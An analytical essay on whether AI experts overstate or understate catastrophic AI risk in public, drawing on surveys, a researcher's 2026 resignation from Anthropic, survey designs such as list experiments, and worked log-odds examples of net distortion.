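Assumptions about the speed of progress matter just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were five times as high in a rapid-progress scenario as in a slow-progress one. For small probabilities, that is a difference of about 1.6 in log odds, as large as the whole gap between the eleven public figures and the survey. Two honest people who agree about how dangerous each scenario is could therefore differ by that much because only one expects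 rapid progress.

Experts also disagree widely in private. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month to map the full range of their views, along with the public's. In one survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. These answers are 2.3 apart in log odds. So an expert whose public statement is 1 or 1.5 from the median in log odds isn't necessarily exaggerating, because many of her colleagues are that far from it in private.

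### Dates in public and in surveys

Forecast dates are easier to compare than probabilities of extinction, because more people have given them and some of the dates have already passed. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts compared predictions of human-level AI that people had volunteered in public with predictions given in surveys. The volunteered dates were earlier, but by less than a decade at the median. Exaggeration could explain the gap, but so could a selection effect, since someone who expects such AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The comparison is mainly of historical interest, because it predates modern language models and most of the rewards that experts can now get for a warning.

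A newer comparison supports the same conclusion but is more favorable to the public statements. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Company leaders had predicted slightly too much progress, but their forecasts held up well if "six months" was taken to mean anything from six to 18 months. Surveyed experts had predicted too little, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were further off. In the Expert Survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one.

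Todd's comparison can't show whether the company leaders were sincere. They had seen unreleased models, so they may have believed the earlier dates they gave. Those dates may also have been slightly too early because the leaders were selling something. But a listener who corrected for that motive by moving the dates toward the survey median would have made the forecasts worse. A survey median can show what researchers believe and still be a bad forecast. Todd's own predictions erred in the same direction as the survey, even though he had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype.

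### Speaking as a group

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes "a real risk" that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. So the penalties for speaking under one's own name did not deter everyone in the companies. But signing with more than a thousand others is less risky than speaking alone, and the statement gives no probability to compare with survey results.

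A statement that so many people sign also has to be mild enough for the least worried of them. As with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the joint text is probably closer to what everybody could accept than to what the average signatory believed. Some signatories went further in added comments, including John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that AI would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

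Another recent survey suggests that many researchers would go further than the statement did. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, while the statement called only for the means to slow down. The difference doesn't measure how much company employees hold back, because the survey respondents and these employees may have little overlap, and people can support a modest proposal in public as a first step toward a larger one.

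### Misjudging what colleagues think

Experts who herd move toward what they think their colleagues believe, and they may be wrong about that. In 2022, Julian Michael and others asked 480 researchers in natural language processing for their own opinions and for predictions of how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed that making existing methods larger could solve practically any important problem in their field, but on average they predicted that 47% would agree. Opinions about scale have changed a great deal since then, but the survey still shows that researchers in the same field can badly misjudge one another's views. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

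Such mistakes could make herding much worse. Suppose Pickering privately puts the risk at 20%, and to fit in she moves a third of the way, in log odds, toward her colleagues' estimate. If she knows that they say 10%, she will say 16%. If she wrongly thinks they say 2%, she will say about 10%. Her colleagues will then hear a lower figure than she believes and may lower their own public estimates. The same thing happens in Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, where each student takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

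Publishing a survey can therefore change what experts are willing to say, even if it doesn't change their minds about the danger. A researcher who learns that a 10% estimate is common has less reason to fear being thought a crank for giving one. One way to look for this effect is to check whether researchers' public estimates rose after the 2023 survey made headlines, although the technology's rapid progress at the time could also have raised them.

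People who follow AI closely can also misjudge the public's interest in it. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. The forecasters were about right on benchmark scores and underestimated companies' revenue, but they overestimated how much the public would care about AI. An expert who makes the same mistake may expect a warning to get more attention than it will.

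### Designs that could isolate the distortion

A survey could measure the effect of attribution by telling a random half of its respondents that their names will be published with their answers. Because the split is random, the two groups should hold the same private estimates on average. If the median risk estimate was 10% without names and 6% with them, the average researcher would be understating the risk in public by about 0.55 in log odds.

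The spread of the answers would also be informative, because the average could stay the same whether attribution makes people herd or exaggerate. Named answers should cluster more closely around the consensus than anonymous ones if people herd, and spread out more if they exaggerate. For example, sceptics might lower their estimates and worried researchers raise theirs by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged.

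The main difficulty is that some people will quit when they learn they will be named, and they may be the ones with the most to hide. The organizers could avoid this by inviting only researchers who agree in advance to either condition. The result would then apply only to people who are willing to speak publicly, but those are the people whose statements the public has to interpret. If researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 2 in log odds, 250 people in each group would be enough to give a good chance of detecting an average shift of 0.5.

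Another approach is to pay for accuracy. Suppose each respondent receives $100 minus $100 × (p − outcome)², where p is her stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes 30% and says so, she can expect $79. If she says 50%, she can expect $75. Whatever she believes, she can expect the most money by reporting it honestly, but exaggerating by 20 points costs her only $4 on average. A payment like this can make people think harder, but it won't outweigh a book contract, so the answers have to stay private as well.

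Paying experts for accurate forecasts can work for benchmark scores or company revenue, which people already forecast and score, but not for extinction. A partial substitute is to ask experts what other experts will say at a later date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked such a question about the speed of AI progress, and the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed something like a rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after critics objected. Paying for accuracy on such a question would reward experts for guessing the future consensus, so it could encourage the herding that payment was supposed to remove.

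A list experiment protects respondents by never asking them for the sensitive answer on its own. Half of them, chosen at random, see a list of four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed papers for a conference this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth, such as "I think AI is more dangerous than I say in public". If the first group reports an average of 1.8 and the second 2.2, the fifth statement must account for the difference of 0.4, so about 40% of researchers think AI is more dangerous than they say in public. Nobody can tell which ones, except in the rare case where someone reports that all five are true. A good list therefore includes harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person.

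This protection makes the estimates less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, researchers who put 500 people in each group could conclude only that the true share probably lies between 28% and 52%. To find a distortion, they would also have to ask some people directly and compare the results. If 30% admitted the view when asked openly and 40% held it, a study would need roughly 1,700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more people in total than answered the 2023 Expert Survey, so a list experiment would be more practical for finding large distortions than small ones.

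Nobody appears to have used a list experiment or random attribution to study what AI researchers believe about catastrophe. Random attribution would be easier to add to an existing survey. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random and contacts researchers individually, so it could set aside a few hundred volunteers and tell half that their names would appear beside their answers.

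## What insiders say their colleagues believe in private

Nobody has run an experiment asking AI experts for both a public and a private estimate of the risk from AI, but Geoffrey Hinton has given both and explained why he usually gives the lower one. About 38 minutes into a 2024 video, he said of the existential threat, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He said that a figure of 10% to 20% took into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

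Hinton's 50% and 15%, the middle of his usual range, differ by 1.73 in log odds, twice the gap for the herding Pickering. The difference is an incentive distortion only if he would say 50% when nothing depended on his answer. Averaging is the likelier explanation, although the words "I actually think" suggest that he might say 50%. The rest of the remark describes averaging his independent impression, 50%, with other people's views, which would make 10% to 20% his private estimate. He mentioned that other people disagreed with him but didn't mention fearing their scorn, and someone hiding an estimate would be unlikely to announce it on video. He had also left Google the year before to speak freely.

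It makes sense for Hinton to average his estimate with other people's if they have evidence or judgment that he lacks, but less sense if they are mostly repeating one another. Suppose the people he knows say 10%. If he gives his own impression of 50% a weight of one-fifth, which is modest for a founder of the field, and averages in log odds, he gets about 15%.

### Counting the consensus twice

Hinton's averaging can mislead a listener who also averages. Suppose she starts from the same 10% consensus and also wants to give his judgment a weight of one-fifth. If she hears his own impression of 50%, she moves to about 15%. If she hears only his averaged figure of 15% and moves a fifth of the way toward it, she ends up at about 11%. She has counted the consensus twice, once as her starting point and once inside his figure, so his impression gets a weight of only one twenty-fifth. The average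 of many honest forecasts has the same flaw.

Deference can even hide a whole profession's change of mind. Suppose new evidence separately convinces each of twenty researchers that the risk is 50%, but each knows only that the others last said 10%. If they all defer as Hinton may have done, all twenty say 15%. The next time they are asked, they see a consensus of 15% and say 20%, and the time after that they say about 25%, although each had an impression of 50% from the start. A colleague who heard them talk in private could truthfully report that they were far more worried than their public estimates suggested, but she would be wrong to conclude that they were afraid to say so.

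Someone combining several experts' views should therefore ask for their independent impressions. When relying on a single expert, it is better to use the figure that already takes other people's views into account.

### Coxon's account of his colleagues

Jacob Coxon accused his colleagues of hiding their fears. He was 27 and had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text. On September 8, 2026, he announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI before then. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed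 what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but felt they had to win the race.

In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Several colleagues publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening that he was correct, and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate",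 according to Lichtenberg.

Five days after the resignation, Amodei said in a CNN interview that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disputed. The blogger paddo (2026), who reports the remark in *I Agree With Jacob*, points out that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei's call to slow AI development, published the day before, ruled out halting training. Amodei also said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Since he wanted a slowdown, he presumably meant that companies had played the risks down.

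Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic are afraid, but neither described an executive who says one thing to reporters and another to colleagues. Hubinger's figure doesn't confirm Coxon's date, because "the next decade" runs to 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over those ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030. Such differences are easily lost in retelling, and paddo's summary of the episode changes Hubinger's period to "this decade".

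Some other evidence suggests that leaders soften their language. Anthropic's official reply to the resignation, as reported by paddo, cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while its head of alignment science was saying that the company had no plan. Earlier in 2026, Amodei had complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that sensational voices, using language that reminded people of religion or science fiction, had made a backlash against concern about AI inevitable. An executive who believes this has a reason to sound measured even if he is very worried.

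But people can use measured language without giving a lower estimate of the risk. Amodei had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Days before Coxon's post, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also described AI as entering a frightening phase, VandeHei and Allen report. Coxon may have been right about many senior people, but some of the most senior were already warning the public under their own names.

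People can also adjust what they say in private to suit their listeners. Suppose an executive privately puts the risk at 20%, but always moves his stated estimate a third of the way, in log odds, toward that of the people he is talking to. He tells a newspaper whose readers expect 5% that the risk is 13%, and tells colleagues who say 50% that it is 28%. A colleague who compared the two statements would find a gap of 0.98 in log odds, but only 0.52 of that comes from understating the risk to the newspaper. The other 0.46 comes from overstating it to colleagues. A worried researcher may also hear more fear than a cheerful one would, because people tend to confide in someone who will sympathize. Coxon's account could therefore be honest and still make the gap between public statements and private estimates seem too large.

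### Doubts about Coxon

Critics questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months, but Paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would mean about two months, and mentions critics who say six weeks. Marcus, who rejects much of what Coxon says about extinction, noted that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI and called it absurd to describe him as an entry-level employee. Still, Coxon had little time to learn what Anthropic's leaders say in private. He knew OpenAI much better, and by his own account people there took the danger less seriously.

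The launch was coordinated. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day, which made the launch look more like a campaign. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon had told advocacy groups his plans and asked them to spread the word, but he considers such preparation normal and believes that Coxon was sincere. Coxon clearly wanted a large audience, but he would have wanted one just as much whether he feared for humanity or liked attention.

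Claims about who was behind Coxon have less support. Marcus found no real evidence for a widely shared description of him as a Democratic operative. Paddo thinks the claims about a money trail through safety-advocacy fellowships are weak, though he notes that nobody has answered them.

A better objection, from the journalist Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, is that Coxon gave no documents or specific incidents. An email in which an executive gave a higher estimate than they had given the press would have been direct evidence of the gap. Coxon may have felt bound by confidentiality, but readers still have only his description of what he heard. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. That weakens his case against the company, so someone seeking publicity would be unlikely to volunteer it.

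Marcus thought Coxon's posts were most valuable for what they revealed about the state of mind inside the companies. He saw less reason to trust insiders' judgment about how the world works outside their technical field.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that the companies pursue such risky systems because of a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. Lambert, too, describes people at the leading companies as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their understanding of technical progress. If Newport and Lambert are right, the insiders are sincere but biased. Coxon would then have reported their private estimates correctly, but readers who want to know the actual risk would still have to adjust those estimates for the influence of the insiders'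 peers.

### Released belief or reward for alarm

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. Hubinger's reply had 37 million within two days. Paddo attributes the difference mainly to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's account. Lambert says the attack on Hugging Face and AI's recent mathematical results had already made people outside the industry pay attention. Lichtenberg also cites public anger about data centers, which few people felt when Leike resigned.

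Those views are a poor measure of Coxon's incentive, because only a reward he expected could have influenced what he wrote. Based on earlier resignations, he could have expected one to six million views, perhaps somewhat more with a newspaper's help. Lambert thinks nobody involved knew how far the posts would spread. But the next researcher to resign will know that an audience of more than 100 million is possible. A desire for attention is therefore a more plausible explanation for warnings made after that week than for Coxon's.

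Two processes could have led his colleagues to speak up. One is a preference cascade, in which people who have kept a belief to themselves reveal it once they see others doing so. Suppose a hundred employees all put the risk at 20%. One will say so regardless, another will say so once one colleague has, a third once two colleagues have, and so on. When the first speaks, the other 99 eventually follow. But if the second is on vacation, no one follows, even though the employees' beliefs are the same. So the lack of a similar response when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February doesn't show that his colleagues disagreed with him, and the response to Coxon doesn't show that they had become more worried since.

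The other possibility is that colleagues saw how much attention Coxon was getting and wanted some of it. This would produce a similar burst of posts, but the estimates in them would be higher than those the same people had previously given to friends or in anonymous surveys. In a preference cascade, the public estimates would match the earlier private ones. Nobody has published a comparison of public and earlier private estimates for Hubinger or Marks.

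Evidence from before the resignation favors the cascade. VandeHei and Allen had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. Anonymous sources can't become famous by talking to reporters, though they may still hope to influence the coverage. The reporters gave no probabilities. Marks had signed the July statement on pacing AI development, which called only for tools that could slow development if necessary. He now wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that this had been the intent of the statement. So two months before Coxon resigned, at least one signatory had wanted more than the statement called for.

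A rumor from the same summer is much weaker evidence. Michael Trazzi, who organized protests outside AI companies, claimed to have seen private messages about two company heads' views on a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* noted that Trazzi gave no evidence, but guessed that the claim was true and that the two were Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Amodei's September essay made the guess a little more plausible, though he may have changed his mind by then.

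Even a real cascade can overrepresent worried employees, since Anthropic employees who put the risk at 1% had little reason to join the discussion. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading companies shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it's a majority. The posts show that some people at these companies have serious private fears, but not how common those fears are.

### Costly acts, early statements and colleagues who stayed

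Many people took Coxon's loss of equity as proof of his sincerity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), employees had to stay at Anthropic for six months before they owned any shares, and he left after four, giving up shares he would soon have received. Nobody has published their value, but it may have been large, since Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

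If Coxon had mainly wanted publicity, he could have waited two months and had both the shares and the audience. Leaving early suggests that speaking out then mattered more to him than the money. He may have wanted to speak before the share sale, when a warning could most change Anthropic's behavior, or thought that reporters would soon lose interest. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement is clearer evidence of sincerity, because he risked shares he had already earned and did not want the attention.

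Coxon said, correctly, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares could rise if warnings of extinction work as marketing for the whole industry, or fall if the warnings lead to strict laws. Since he was asking for strict measures, his remaining financial interest probably conflicted with what he was saying.

A personal sacrifice is also weak evidence of how high someone's estimate of the risk is. A researcher might resign whether she thinks the chance that her work will help kill everyone is 2% or 50%. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he takes the danger seriously, but not of which of those chances he means by "could".

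Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, but that is weak evidence for or against their believing what they say. Marks explained that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can consistently stay to reduce it if she expects the technology to arrive with or without her. A well-paid employee who was only pretending to be worried would stay too.

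Statements made before warnings brought rewards are useful because later rewards can't have caused them. Coxon made none in public, so there is no earlier estimate to compare with what he says now. He did come across *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), so his interest in the subject probably began long before any prospect of fame. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher", which suggests that his views were not unusual among his peers.

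Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median that machine-learning researchers gave in a 2022 survey for the risk from losing control of AI. They answered anonymously, before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, so a figure of 10% did not originate in the recent rush of attention. The two figures are only partly comparable, because the survey question set no deadline. The survey also can't show whether rewards have since pushed some people's expected dates closer.

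The best evidence for the private fear Coxon described is corroboration from current employees, who could lose their jobs for embarrassing the company. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before the share sale. Marketing doesn't easily explain why he would volunteer that Anthropic had no plan for controlling its future products. But he risked less than an employee elsewhere might have, because his chief executive had long expressed similar fears and sided with Coxon within a week.

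The three Anthropic colleagues were not independent witnesses either. Suppose each would be three times as likely to confirm Coxon's account if fear was widespread at the company as if it was rare. If they had reached their views separately, their three confirmations would multiply the odds that fear was widespread by 27. But all three work on safety, a job that attracts worried people, and they probably talk to one another a lot, so their confirmations may multiply the odds by little more than three.

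Some of the evidence comes from people outside those teams. Coxon himself worked on making models more capable. Paddo reports that two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. Clark notes that senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies signed the July statement, so the concern is not confined to Anthropic. But the signatories didn't have to say whether their bosses sound calmer in public than in private, and the public evidence for that is still mostly Coxon's word.

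## Estimating the net effect

Coxon said that senior people at AI companies understate their fears in public, and critics such as Weiss-Blatt say that campaigners exaggerate theirs. If both are right, the public could be hearing too much alarm overall or too little. The net effect depends on how large each distortion is, how many experts share it, and how often journalists quote them.

A listener can start by converting each expert's public estimate of the risk to log odds, then subtract the amount by which rewards or penalties raised it, or add back the amount by which they lowered it. Converting the result back to a probability gives a guess at the expert's private estimate. The listener can then average these guesses, weighting each view by how many experts hold it rather than by how often the public hears it.

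### Three invented experts

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a campaigner says the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50%, a laboratory manager says 10% and an academic says 5%, which gives an average of 21.7%. Suppose also that the campaigner's donors and audience have raised her stated estimate by 0.8 in log odds, that the manager's fear of alarming investors has lowered his by 0.7, and that the academic says what he believes.

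The campaigner's 50% is 0 in log odds. Subtracting the push of 0.8 gives −0.8, or 31%. The manager's 10% is −2.20, and adding 0.7 gives −1.50, or 18%. The private estimates average 18%, so the public statements are almost 4 points too high on average. But if the campaigner's push is only +0.4 and the manager's is −1.2, the private estimates average 24%, and the same statements are too low on average.

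| Speaker | Public statement | First guess at the push | Private estimate | Second guess at the push | Private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 50% | +0.8 | 31% | +0.4 | 40% |
| Laboratory manager | 10% | −0.7 | 18% | −1.2 | 27% |
| Academic | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Average | 21.7% | | 18% | | 24% |

The earlier comparison of each type of speaker supports the direction of these pressures, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Both guesses about their strength are plausible, and they give opposite answers about whether experts overstate the risk on average.

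Equal and opposite pushes would not cancel either, because a push of 0.1 in log odds moves an estimate by about 2.5 percentage points near 50% but by only 0.9 near 10%. If the campaigner's push is +0.8, the manager's has to be about −1.3 to leave the average percentage undistorted. Under the first guess, a listener who averaged the log odds instead of the percentages would find almost no net distortion, because the average would be 15.3% in public and 14.8% in private.

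Trying a range of pushes is safer. If the campaigner's push is between 0 and +1 and the manager's is between 0 and −1.5, the average private estimate could be between 14% and 29%. The public average of 21.7% is near the middle of that range, so the listener has reason to be less certain about what the experts believe, but no reason to move the average up or down.

### Who gets heard

Suppose that the campaigner receives 80% of the news coverage and the other two receive 10% each. The public hears a weighted average of 41.5%, about 23 points above the 18% that the three privately believe under the first guess. With the same coverage but honest statements from all three, the public would have heard 27%. About 14 points of the excess therefore come from exaggeration, after allowing for the manager's understatement, and about 9 come from the uneven coverage.

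If reporters had covered all the experts equally, the same pressures would have raised the risk estimate the public heard by less than 4 points. Most of the distortion in this example arises because reporters call the person who exaggerates.

Under the second guess, the public would have heard 35% if experts had spoken honestly and the coverage had been the same. The experts' statements are too low on average, but the public hears 41.5%, far above their private average of 24%. So experts can play down the danger while the news exaggerates what they think.

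Real coverage of AI is at least as concentrated as in the example, though the people who get most of it aren't necessarily the most alarmed. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States. In each country, the ten most mentioned scholars received more than 70% of the mentions. But academics are a minority of the people journalists quote about AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, 67% of the people quoted in *The New York Times*' coverage worked in the commercial technology industry.

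If the laboratory manager got 67% of the coverage and the other two shared the rest equally, the public would hear an average of 15.8%, which is below the private average under either guess. The technology industry includes many people besides laboratory managers, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that even the direction of the coverage effect depends on which news people follow.

Climate researchers have measured the gap between expertise and fame more thoroughly. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) tracked 386 prominent contrarians and 386 expert scientists through about 200,000 research publications and 100,000 media articles. A similar count for AI that also recorded each person's stated probability would let a listener replace the invented coverage shares with real ones.

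The example also gives the three experts equal weight. Suppose a field of 100 people contains 5 campaigners, 15 laboratory managers and 80 academics who think like their counterparts above. Their public statements now average 8.0%, and their private estimates, under the first guess, average 8.3%. The same pushes that made the field overstate the risk now make it understate the risk slightly, because managers outnumber campaigners three to one.

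A headcount of experts should include those who never estimate the probability of extinction. In the University College London survey of AI researchers, 5.1% named hype as their greatest worry about AI and 3.4% named existential risk, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. Researchers who worry mainly about hype probably have little interest in publishing an estimate, so collections of these estimates tend to leave them out.

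Counting how many experts hold each view also has a weakness. People who hear mostly one side's arguments, as Sempere suspects his own community does, may agree without having judged the question independently. Someone who wants to know the actual risk may therefore have good reason to give some experts more weight than others.

### When opposite distortions cancel

Suppose the campaigner privately believes the risk is 31% and the manager believes it is 29%. If the campaigner's push is +0.8 and the manager's is −1.3, they publicly say 50% and 10%. The average is still 30%, but the public concludes that the experts are deeply divided when they nearly agree.

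This apparent disagreement depends less on the guesses than the average does. The campaigner and the manager are 40 points apart in public but only about 13 points apart in private under either guess in the table. Incentives push their public estimates in opposite directions, so removing both pushes brings the estimates closer together, whichever push is larger. If experts were mostly herding, the public would instead see too little disagreement.

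The manager's understatement offsets the campaigner's overstatement in the average, but this doesn't help someone who hears only one of them. Under the first guess, a newspaper reader who knows only the campaigner's figure will think her true estimate is 19 points higher than it is. Each speaker may also feel pressure in both directions. These pressures would cancel if, for example, a company head gained 0.6 from seeming to build something powerful and lost 0.6 because regulators are nervous, but the two amounts need not be equal.

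Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, explain how opposing distortions can also increase each other. In their model, each member of a group knows one part of the evidence and reports a number, and a central body averages the numbers. Some members want the average to be higher than the evidence warrants, and others want it to be lower.

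Suppose a group averages the numbers reported by its three members, one of whom always reports honestly. The second wants to raise the average by 5 points, so she adds 15 to her number, because it counts for only a third. The third wants to lower the average by 5, so he subtracts 30, half of it to cancel her addition. She responds by raising her addition to 45, and he responds by subtracting 60. Rausser and colleagues prove that this process can't reach an equilibrium unless the permitted numbers have a limit.

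When reports have upper and lower limits, the model has a stable outcome. If the two sides mirror each other, their distortions cancel out in the average, and only a member with no bias, exactly in the middle, reports honestly. Some information is still lost because exaggerated reports pile up at the limits. If one person's evidence points to 80 and another's points to 95, both might report 100, and nobody could tell them apart. Subtracting the exaggeration therefore works only for reports that fall short of the limit.

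Rausser and colleagues find that refusing very extreme answers doesn't help when the sides are balanced, because the exaggerators adjust to the new limits. Limits so tight that they exclude some honest answers make everyone worse off.

Most people who hear about AI risk don't mechanically average the estimates they hear, so the model overstates the incentive to escalate. It fits best when an article quotes one expert from each side and the reader settles on a view in between. An expert who expects to be quoted opposite someone who scoffs at the risk then has a reason to sound more alarmed than she would alone, and the scoffer has the same reason to sound more scornful.

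Averaging offers much less protection when the speakers want similar things. Banks used to set LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, by submitting estimates of their own borrowing costs, and the formula ignored the most extreme estimates. The banks had a stake in the result, and charges that some had manipulated it led to large settlements.

Even if overstatements and understatements cancel out perfectly, the average of experts' public estimates will only match the average of their private ones. That average may still be far from the truth, and in a forecasting contest, the average of exaggerated forecasts can be closer to the truth than the average of honest ones.

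### Mistakes in discounting

Listeners can easily correct only the statement from the side they dislike. Under the first guess, correcting both statements gives an average of 18%. A sceptic who corrects only the campaigner's statement gets 15%, while a worried listener who corrects only the manager's gets 24%. Both can justify their correction by pointing to a real motive the speaker had to misstate the risk.

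Another mistake is to count one motive twice. A listener might subtract 0.8 from the campaigner's log odds for everything she gains from alarm, then subtract another 0.4 for her grants. That puts her private estimate at 23% instead of 31%, though the 0.8 already included the grants. Selection is particularly easy to count twice. If reporters call the campaigner because she is alarmed, her view should get less weight in the average, but their choice isn't a reason to think she believes less than she says.

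People also mistake sincere bias for lying. The pushes in this procedure cover only the gap between what experts say and what they believe, not bias in the belief itself. A campaigner who says 50%, and believes it because of the people around her, has a push of zero. A listener who still subtracts 0.8 from her log-odds, which gives 31%, will be wrong about what she believes, even if 31% happens to be a better estimate of the risk. The opposite error is to stop doubting her estimate once she has proved her sincerity, since the people around her may still have influenced it.

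Patients make a similar mistake about their doctors, according to Loewenstein, Sah and Cain in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*. Patients accept that payments from drug companies can bias doctors in general, but resist the idea that their own doctor is biased. Loewenstein and colleagues think this is partly because people imagine bias as deliberate deception, when even well-meaning professionals find it hard to resist the unconscious influence of incentives.

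A listener can also mistake a speaker's deference to other people's views for fear of ridicule. Hinton seems to have reached his figure of 10% to 20% by averaging his own impression with other people's. A listener who assumes he lowered it to avoid ridicule, and raises it to compensate, will recover his independent impression but take it for his private estimate. If the listener then averages that result with figures from other experts who have already deferred to their peers, Hinton's impression gets too much weight and the other experts' impressions get too little.

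The last difficulty is that speakers may respond to the discount. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then guessed its value with advice from someone who had examined it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in some rounds the experimenters told the guesser so. Disclosure made these advisers exaggerate more. The guessers discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and ended up with less money than guessers who were not told about the conflict.

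Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, give two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers expected their partners to discount their advice and tried to offset this, and they felt freer to exaggerate once their partners had fair warning. The advisers had a plain financial reward for high guesses. Few AI experts have one, so the effect on them could be much weaker.

A customary discount can even give an honest speaker a reason to exaggerate. If everyone subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds of whatever probability a campaigner states, one who honestly says 50% will leave her listeners thinking that she believes 31%. She would have to say 69% for them to understand that she believes 50%. Looking for a second expert with similar knowledge and no similar reward is safer than applying a discount, and Loewenstein and colleagues recommend the same to patients.

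### Attempts to estimate the direction

No one appears to have published an estimate of how much incentives, on net, distort experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The nearest thing is a rough comparison of forecast dates by AI Impacts. It matched surveys with volunteered predictions from similar groups of people and found that the survey dates were zero to two decades later, but it did not control for most other differences. Based on this comparison, AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the gap between public statements and surveys at less than a decade.

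AI Impacts attributed the gap mostly to who speaks and which predictions people record. An author who expects human-level AI in 2070 may not mention it in a book about 2050. People who collect predictions can also introduce bias. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet that none would, one collection recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

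None of these explanations requires anyone to misstate a belief. If they account for part of the gap, exaggeration accounts for at most the rest, so incentives probably distorted those dates only slightly. The comparison can't detect a bias that also affects surveys, such as the tendency of people who are optimistic about AI to join the field.

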